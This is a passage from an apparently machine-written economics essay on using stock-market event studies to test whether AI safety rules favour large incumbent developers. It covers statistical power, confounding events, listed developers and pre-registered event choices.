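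Shares in companies exposed to AI can outperform others even in weeks without a major model release. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* measured how closely each company's shares moved with growth in the use of AI models between January 2024 and April 2026. The most exposed fifth of companies returned about 0.6% a week more than the least exposed fifth, and 0.34% more when the study excluded the weeks of frontier releases. A researcher who compared the two groups over a fortnight in that period would have found an average gap of about 1.2% even with no new rule.

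An AI release can also prompt the rule, as OPEC's price rise prompted oil regulation in 1973. Investors may then still be reacting to the release when the rule is announced.

### When the rule is also news about the technology

When a government acts against a danger, it also tells investors that it believes the danger is real. Suppose officials announce that developers must have their models tested at a secure laboratory, because an unreleased model has proved alarmingly good at designing weapons. Investors learn that compliance will cost money, but also that AI is more capable than they had thought and can presumably do many profitable things as well. Economists have found this *information effect* in studies of central banks, where a rise in interest rates can lift share prices because investors take it as a sign that the bank expects a strong economy.

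The formula for partial anticipation left this out, since it assumed that an announcement changes only the chance of the rule. If the announcement also changes V, the company's value without the rule, the change in its market value is

ΔP = ΔV + Δ*p* × G

where Δ*p* is the change in the rule's probability and G is the rule's effect on the company. Say the rule would cost a developer 5% of its value and the announcement raises its chance by 40 percentage points. That takes 2% off the shares. If investors also decide that the technology is worth more, and this adds 3%, the shares rise by 1%. An event study would report a gain for the incumbent from a rule that costs it money.

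Frontier releases give a rough idea of how large the information effect could be, because investors also learn from them what AI can do. After adjustment, these releases opened a gap of 0.9% between the most and least exposed shares. A government announcement would probably move shares less, unless officials knew something that the public did not. But the incumbent's gain from driving out rivals was 2.4% in the worked example at the start, so an information effect of 1% would be enough to make the estimate unreliable.

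Shares in companies that AI threatens can help tell the two explanations apart. Legal publishers lost value when Anthropic launched its tool, and they should lose value again if a government's warning persuades investors that AI is stronger than they thought. If a rule mainly makes AI services more expensive, the same publishers should gain, because their new competitors have to charge more. This check can't distinguish a warning about AI's strength from an increase in customer trust, because publishers would lose value in both cases.

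The reversal test is more useful here. If a judge strikes the law down on constitutional grounds, nobody learns anything new about what the models can do. If a developer's shares rose only because of the information effect, they should therefore rise again, by the amount the rule would have cost the developer, rather than fall.

The November 2026 elections had little of this effect, because a vote against a data centre reflects what people think of their electricity bills, and investors learn nothing from it about the abilities of the model running there.

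### A small part of a very large company

If frontier models account for 10% of a conglomerate's value, and a rule makes that business worth 5% more, the company's shares rise by 0.5%. For a company worth $4 trillion, that is $20 billion, but it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements. With a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, a 0.5% move has a *t* of 0.33. The model business would have to gain or lose about 29% of its value in a day for the change in share price to be significant at the usual 5% level.

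Averaging over many announcements would help in principle, but no country has passed enough AI safety laws. A researcher would need about 70 independent announcements of similar size to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.5% effect.

The same arithmetic can be used to check large moves. Microsoft rose 6.7% on 4 November. If frontier models had been 10% of its value and nothing else about the company had changed, their value would have had to rise 67% that day. Most of the rise must have had other causes, such as lower oil prices, lower bond yields or relief that the company might not have to spend so much on data centres.

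A rule can also affect a conglomerate's other businesses. Suppose a company has 10% of its value in AI models and 30% in cloud computing. A law that slows the release of new models might protect its model business from smaller rivals and raise that business's value by 5%, but also reduce demand for its cloud services and cut their value by 2%. These changes would move the share price by +0.5% and −0.6%, for a net fall of 0.1%. An event study would find no effect or a tiny loss, even though the model business had gained the advantage that critics of AI rules predicted.

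Dividing the abnormal return by 10% doesn't solve this because, like the correction for partial anticipation, it scales up the noise too. Companies also rarely disclose enough about their model businesses for outsiders to know whether the right figure is 10% or 4%.

### Why no reaction can mean very little

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If it became law, it would plausibly be the most expensive AI rule ever for Nvidia and the frontier developers. But it had little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, so the proposal could probably have had only a small effect on share prices.

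If the ban would halve Nvidia's value and the bill's introduction raised its chance of passing from 0.5% to 1%, Nvidia's shares should have fallen by 0.25%. With a daily standard deviation of 2.5%, that gives a *t*-statistic of 0.1. To produce a statistically significant fall, the introduction would have had to raise the chance of a ban by almost ten percentage points, which hardly anyone would have believed.

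Even if Nvidia's abnormal return on the day had been exactly zero, that would not show that investors saw no cost in a ban on superintelligence. The 95% confidence interval for the abnormal return would run from −4.9% to +4.9%. Dividing by the half-point change in probability gives an interval for the full effect from −980% to +980%. A share can't lose more than 100% of its value, so this interval includes every possible loss.

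A large reaction would have been just as hard to attribute to the bill. If Nvidia had fallen 5% that day, the bill could explain the drop only if it had become ten percentage points more likely to pass, so it would make more sense to look for other news.

Investors may learn most about the prospects of bills like this one from elections. The midterms changed who would control Congress from January 2027, which slightly changed the odds of dozens of proposals, from data-centre pauses to outright bans. If the results raised the chance of a ban from 1% to 3%, Nvidia's shares should have fallen 1% for that reason. They fell 12.2% over the two days, but any loss due to the ban can't be separated from the effects of everything else voters decided.

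### What better data could fix

Minute-by-minute prices would clear up much of the confusion over dates. AMD published its results on the evening of 3 November, probably before any of the important races had a winner, so after-hours trading in the next few minutes should show most of the effect of the results. Overnight futures prices could show how investors responded as each state reported.

Shorter windows also cut the noise. A daily standard deviation of 1.5% corresponds to roughly 0.24% over ten minutes of trading, so the 0.5% gain from a conglomerate's model business would have a *t*-statistic of about 2.1. A ten-minute window works only if investors grasp the whole effect of a rule in that time. After the midterms they seem to have taken two days, if the election caused the price moves.

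Better information about companies would help to separate the effect of construction limits from that of other news. For example, Ohio voters passed several data-centre measures. If investors were reacting to those, operators with sites planned in Ohio should have lost more than similar operators elsewhere, whereas general worries about borrowing or a bubble would have affected both groups. For safety rules, researchers would need a list of which developers each clause covers and what those developers already do.

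A betting market on a bill's passage, like the one Meng used for the climate bill, would show how much the odds had changed. For a bill as unlikely to pass as Sanders's, it would confirm that the expected price change was too small to measure, and the researcher would have to wait until the odds moved further.

Finer price data can't remove the information effect, because investors learn of the rule and the government's warning at the same time. It also can't isolate a rule's effect on a conglomerate's AI business when the rule affects its other businesses too. Measuring that effect would require shares in a company that does little besides develop AI, but several of the most important developers have gone years without listed shares.

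As AI spreads, it gets harder to find companies that AI news doesn't affect, which researchers need as a control group to estimate what AI shares would have done without a rule. Shops and hospitals would once have seemed safe choices, but *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* found the most positive exposure in retail, and the most negative in health and in non-durable goods such as food. If a government's warning about AI raises retail shares and lowers hospital shares, a developer whose own shares don't move will look like a loser compared with retailers and a winner compared with hospitals.

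## How could a credible test of AI rules be built?

Investors can now buy shares in a company that does little besides develop frontier models, because Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Nearly every AI safety rule so far came before that date, so a good test will have to rely mainly on future rules. Researchers will have to choose the events and write down their predictions before they see any prices.

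### Which developers have a share price

Prices from the first weeks of a listing are hard to use. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed their first day about 17% higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. AP (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion when trading began. The shares opened at $111.50 and fell to about $97 within roughly half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Anyone studying a rule announced that morning would have had to separate its effect from the 13% fall. The market model also needs a history of returns, and Anthropic won't have 120 trading days of them until mid-May 2027.

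SpaceX has had a share price for slightly longer. Its shares were due to start trading on 12 June 2026, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX to debut on Nasdaq at 1.77 trln USD valuation* (2026). The company bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February. SpaceX's prospectus, the *S-1/A* (2026), shows that the AI business, which includes the social network X, brought in $3.2 billion of the group's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025, or 17%. But it took 76% of capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. Investors may give the AI business much more weight than its sales suggest, but outsiders can't tell how much more, so SpaceX is not a pure-play AI company.

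OpenAI has no listed shares. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year because of "everything happening with safety" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). If developers wait for a calm political moment before they list, the test will have the fewest share prices to use when news about regulation is most dramatic.

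| Developer | Share price | Problem for a test |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | For many years | AI models are an unknown part of the company's value |
| Zhipu, MiniMax | Hong Kong, since 8 and 9 January 2026 | Chinese policy also moves the shares |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Since 12 June 2026 | Rockets and satellites bring in most of the revenue |
| Anthropic | Since 19 November 2026 | Short history, large swings |
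| OpenAI | None until 2027 | Only funding rounds and private sales |
| Most small challengers | None | Nothing to measure |

### Why the missing losers matter most

The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. In the earlier example, a rule closes twenty small firms and raises a large firm's value by 2.4%. If an announcement lifts the rule's chance from zero to 20%, the large firm's shares should rise by about 0.5%. With a daily standard deviation of 1.5%, that gives a *t* of 0.3, which is indistinguishable from ordinary daily movement. Each small firm stands to lose everything, so its shares should fall by 20%. Even with a daily standard deviation of 4%, that gives a *t* of 5 in magnitude.

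A single event would be enough to detect the small firms' losses if their shares were publicly traded, while detecting the winning firm's gain would take dozens. The rule shifts the same amount of profit in both cases, but that amount is a much larger share of the small firms' value.

Without share prices for the companies a rule hurts, a researcher who finds a gain for incumbents can't easily tell whether it reflects higher costs for rivals, customer trust, or relief that the rule wasn't harsher. The data also leave out these companies systematically. Companies usually list once they are large, so a rule that stops small developers from growing keeps them out of the data.

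### Substitutes for a share price

Staff and early investors in private companies sometimes sell their shares through brokers or in company-organised sales. These are real trades, but they are infrequent, and the company can often block them. Suppose a developer's value has a daily standard deviation of 4% and its shares trade once a month. The change in value between trades then has a standard deviation of about 18%, so a rule would have to move the company's value by about 36% to produce a statistically significant result.

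Funding rounds are even slower. In September OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected, and had not completed even that smaller round. The target valuation fell by about 11% over a period that included a White House agreement on AI, the midterm elections and a sell-off in AI shares, and nobody can tell how much each contributed. A target is also only an asking price, and new investors often get rights that older shares lack, which makes the headline valuation too high.

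Private developers have no daily share price, but listed companies that own part of them do. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) notes that Amazon, one such owner, marked up its Anthropic shares by billions in its second-quarter accounts, but accounts appear only every three months, so they can't date an effect. An owner's share price changes daily, but it also reflects the owner's other assets, which dilute the effect. For example, the Japanese investment group SoftBank owns a large stake in OpenAI. If that stake made up 30% of SoftBank's value, and a rule that would raise OpenAI's value by 5% became 20 percentage points more likely, SoftBank's shares would rise by 0.3%. SoftBank also owns most of the chip designer Arm, whose 11% fall on 5 November 2026 would have hidden an effect that small.

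Bond prices could in principle reveal which companies a rule hurts, since lenders suffer when a company weakens. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that xAI had billions of dollars of debt before SpaceX bought it. But bondholders collect the same interest however well a company does. A developer worth $100 billion with $5 billion of debt could lose a tenth of its value without worrying its lenders, but a developer worth $6 billion with the same debt could not. Bond prices are therefore informative mainly about companies close to financial trouble. Those are the right companies to watch, but most start-ups raise money by selling shares and have no traded bonds.

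Shares in listed Chinese developers are the closest thing to a market price for small challengers. Zhipu went public in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, a day before MiniMax (The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026)). They compete with the American laboratories partly by releasing open-weight models, so their shares should fall if an American rule shuts such models out of the market. Their shares are much less useful for testing rules on audits or safety plans, because American customers may account for little of their revenue. Hong Kong's trading hours don't overlap with New York's, so the shares' reaction to American news is an overnight price change that also reflects whatever else happened. Both companies are preparing second listings in Shanghai, as China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) describes, and news about those will move the shares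 too.

For American start-ups, the best remaining evidence takes longer to collect. The GDPR study compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals elsewhere, and a study of AI rules could similarly compare deals for developers that a law covers with deals for developers that it exempts. A researcher could also count how many small developers close or are sold within two years. These measures can't show what investors expected on a particular day, but they include companies that never reach a stock exchange.

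### What size thresholds do to the predictions

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both exempt small companies. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and a large frontier developer as a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. KPMG thinks only a few companies currently meet the thresholds.

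Small rivals face no new costs under laws like these, so their shares should stay level or rise slightly. If the shares fall, the more likely reason is that customers have come to prefer developers whose safety plans they can read.

Any gain from raising rivals' costs must then come at the expense of other large developers, so prepared developers should gain and unprepared ones should lose. A researcher has to define preparedness before looking at prices, for instance by whether a company had published a safety policy a year before the bill appeared.

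Exempt companies are also an imperfect control group, because investors look ahead. A start-up that sells $100 million this year and triples its sales every year will pass $500 million in two years. Most of its value comes from profits expected after that point, so the law may lower its share price almost as much as if the company were already covered.

The direct costs of these laws are too small to detect in stock prices. If a safety plan costs $5 million a year, its present value at a 10% discount rate is $50 million, or 0.003% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. Any visible stock-price reaction must therefore come from something other than compliance costs, such as a change in competition or in the chance of stricter rules later.

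The RAISE Act could have provided an unusually good comparison. According to DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025), the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Amendments she had already agreed on with legislators replaced this test with the $500 million revenue threshold. A start-up that had spent $150 million on training and had $50 million in annual revenue would be covered by the signed text but exempt under the amendments, while Alphabet would be covered by both. If the law was a burden, news of the switch should have raised the start-up's value and had much less effect on Alphabet's. But the companies in the start-up's position were private, so they had no publicly traded shares to compare.

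Even a complete list of publicly traded AI developers would be short. Suppose four are above a threshold and two are below it. A common check is how often randomly dividing the six companies into groups of four and two would produce as large a gap in returns. Only 15 such divisions are possible, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1 in 15, or 6.7%, and the result could never be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the gap with gaps on placebo dates avoids this limit.

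### Choosing the events in advance

The midterm sell-off leads to opposite conclusions depending on whether a researcher picks 4 or 5 November. Choosing dates before looking at prices removes that freedom. A workable rule would include every final vote, signature, veto and court decision on laws that cover frontier developers in a fixed list of places, such as the US Congress, California, New York and the EU. The researcher would publish the list, the windows, the benchmark and one main measure before collecting data.

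The list of rules to study has to include those that failed or were weakened. Bills that become law have often lost the clauses that large companies disliked most, so a study of successful bills would mostly cover rules that the industry could accept. Failures also provide the reversal test. If SB 1047 would have protected large developers, Governor Newsom's veto should have lowered their share prices.

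The candidates from 2024 to 2026 vary a lot in quality:

| Date | Event | Main difficulty | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Few suitable share prices | Cleanest |
| 1 July 2025 | US Senate votes 99–1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws | A vast tax and spending bill passed the same day | Mixed |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Little surprise; Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that day | Mixed |
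| 11 December 2025 | Executive order against state AI laws | Leaked draft; OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 that day | Dirty |
| 16 or 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act | Disputed date; weaker amendments already agreed | Mixed |
| June 2026 | US export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos | SpaceX's first trading day, apparently the same day | Dirtiest |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary, and the companies knew of it beforehand | Mixed |

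The SB 1047 veto is the cleanest event to test because it was a single decision on a single bill, and Newsom had to make it by the end of September. He announced it on a Sunday, so all of the reaction should have come when trading opened on Monday. The veto was not a complete surprise, though, since he had voiced doubts about the bill earlier that month. The available stock prices are also a poor measure, because Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were listed but no pure-play AI developer was.

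The December 2025 executive order targeted state laws like SB 53 and might have helped any developer they burdened. DLA Piper notes that the final order dropped an earlier draft's negative references to SB 53. Investors who had read the draft might have learned that California's law was safer than they thought, even though the order as a whole was hostile to state rules. Oracle's shares also fell about 11% on the day of the order after disappointing results, which dragged down other AI shares.

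The RAISE Act's signing date is uncertain, as KPMG gives 16 December and DLA Piper gives 19 December. Signing made the law certain but came with an agreement to drop its ban on releasing models that carry an unreasonable risk of critical harm. These two effects push incumbents' shares in opposite directions, so we could infer very little from an unchanged price.

The export controls on Mythos would be the most interesting event to study, but they are also the most confounded. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* reported that the government imposed the controls on a Friday, and that Anthropic then cut off all public access to Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. Competitors should have gained when what many people considered the most capable public model disappeared. But Amazon and Alphabet, two of the listed competitors, also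 owned part of Anthropic, so the same news helped and hurt them. SpaceX would have been a better choice, but it seems to have had no earlier share prices to compare with. The order also suggested that officials considered the model dangerously capable, which is news about the technology rather than the rule.

Three of the seven events fell on 29 September, one day before the end of a quarter, when many investment funds adjust their holdings. The placebo dates should therefore include the end of September in years without an AI announcement.

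All seven events happened before Anthropic listed its shares. Researchers can use them to show how to run the test, but a convincing result will probably need events from 2027 onwards. If governments produce three or four suitable events a year, a researcher will have ten in about three years.

### Short windows and betting odds

Long event windows can overlap, which makes it hard to separate the effects of different events. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied how bond yields moved around 47 AI model releases between late 2022 and 2025, using 15 trading days on either side of each. These 31-day windows add up to about 1,450 days, but the period had only around 700 trading days, so the average day fell in about two windows. Björkegren separated the effects with a regression that assumes the effects of overlapping events add up. Announcements about AI rules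 will also overlap with model releases, so a study of rules would need to use a similar regression or windows short enough to avoid the overlap.

Björkegren found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 10 basis points around the release of closed models and rose by about 10 around the release of open-weight ones. When he pooled the two groups, the effect was roughly zero. A study that averaged vetoes and signatures without reversing the sign of one of them would make the same mistake. His results for technology shares were too noisy to support confident conclusions.

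The main measure could be the change in stock prices during the ten minutes after news of an AI rule breaks. If the market is closed at the time, the window would run from the previous close to half an hour after the next opening. A one-day window would show whether the first reaction lasted.

Betting markets can show how much each announcement changed a rule's chances. In October 2026 the betting site Polymarket gave a bill on cryptocurrency markets a 5% chance of becoming law, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts the U.S. Clarity Act's odds of passage at just 5%* (2026) reported, and an AI bill could have a contract like this too. The researcher would then combine the events as Meng did for the climate bill:

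G = sum of (Δ*p* × AR) ÷ sum of (Δ*p*)²

Here G is the full effect of the rule as a percentage of the company's value, AR is the abnormal return at each event and Δ*p* is the change in the rule's chance of passing. Suppose a committee vote raises a bill's chance by 40 points and an incumbent's shares rise 1.2%. Later a senator's opposition lowers the chance by 20 points, and the shares fall 0.2%. G is (0.4 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 0.2%) ÷ (0.16 + 0.04) = 2.6%. Events that change the chance more get more weight, and a fall in the shares after a setback also counts as evidence that the rule would benefit the company.

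Betting odds can also reveal leaks. Björkegren notes that a market on which week GPT-5 would be released began to move on 3 August 2025, four days before the launch. If the odds on a bill start to climb the day before a vote, the share-price window must start earlier too.

A contract that pays out if a bill becomes law pays the same amount whatever the bill contains. Its price would have gone to 100% when Hochul signed the RAISE Act, although the law was getting weaker. Researchers could ask a panel of lawyers to score each version's strictness, without telling them how share prices moved. They would also need to check how much money is in the betting market. Random errors in the odds usually pull the estimate of G towards zero, so researchers could miss a real advantage if the contract is thinly traded.

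### How large an effect could ten events detect?

Suppose a group of incumbents is worth $4 trillion in total, and its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day. The standard deviation of the average abnormal return over ten independent events is then 1.5% ÷ √10 = 0.47%. For the test to have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true average effect must be 2.8 times that, or about 1.3% ($53 billion).

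If each event moved the odds by only 20 points, the rule's full effect must be five times that, about 6.6% or $266 billion. In general,

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × σ ÷ (Δ*p* × √*n*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the abnormal return over the window and *n* is the number of events. Shorter windows help a great deal, if investors understand the news quickly:

| Window | σ | Detectable average move | Detectable full effect | In dollars |
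|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1.5% | 1.3% | 6.6% | $266 billion |
| One hour | 0.59% | 0.52% | 2.6% | $104 billion |
| Ten minutes | 0.24% | 0.21% | 1.1% | $43 billion |

With ten events, a test using daily prices would have only about a 17% chance of detecting the 2.4% gain from driving out small rivals. It would need 77 events for an 80% chance. With ten-minute windows, ten events would almost certainly be enough.

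The size of the surprise matters more than the number of events. One event that moves the odds by 60 percentage points is nearly as informative as ten that each move them by 20, because the formula for G squares the change in odds (0.6² is 0.36, and ten times 0.2² is 0.40). But with only one event, unrelated news in the same window could distort the result, so a few big surprises would be better than one big surprise or many small ones.

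A pure-play AI company is useful for the test even if its shares are volatile. If the daily standard deviation of Anthropic's returns settles at 4%, ten events with ten-minute windows could detect a full effect of about 2.8% on the company, which is nearly all AI. For a conglomerate with a standard deviation of 1.5%, the same test could detect an effect of 1.1%, but if AI models are a tenth of the conglomerate's value, the model business would have to gain 11% to produce that effect.

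### Deciding what the results will mean

Researchers should also write down how they will interpret the results before they collect the data. They could reasonably treat a gain of 1% of incumbents' value, or $40 billion in the example, as the smallest that matters.

| Result | What it would do to the case for an incumbent advantage |
|---|---|
| Incumbents gain when a rule advances and lose when it fails, while unprepared large developers or business customers move the opposite way | Support it |
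| Incumbents gain, and so does every other group | Leave it open |
| Incumbents lose when a rule advances, but less than other developers | Weaken it |
| No significant change, and the confidence interval excludes gains above 1% | Weaken it |
| No significant change, and the confidence interval includes gains above 1% | Leave it open |

The last two rows depend on the length of the window. With ten events, 20-point changes in the odds and daily prices, the 95% confidence interval for the full effect is the estimate plus or minus 4.6 percentage points. An estimate of zero would then be compatible with a gain of 4.6%, or $186 billion, so a result close to zero could not weaken the case. With ten-minute windows, the margin is about 0.7 points, and an estimate of zero would rule out a gain of 1%. A researcher who has only daily prices should therefore state in advance that a null result will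 be inconclusive.
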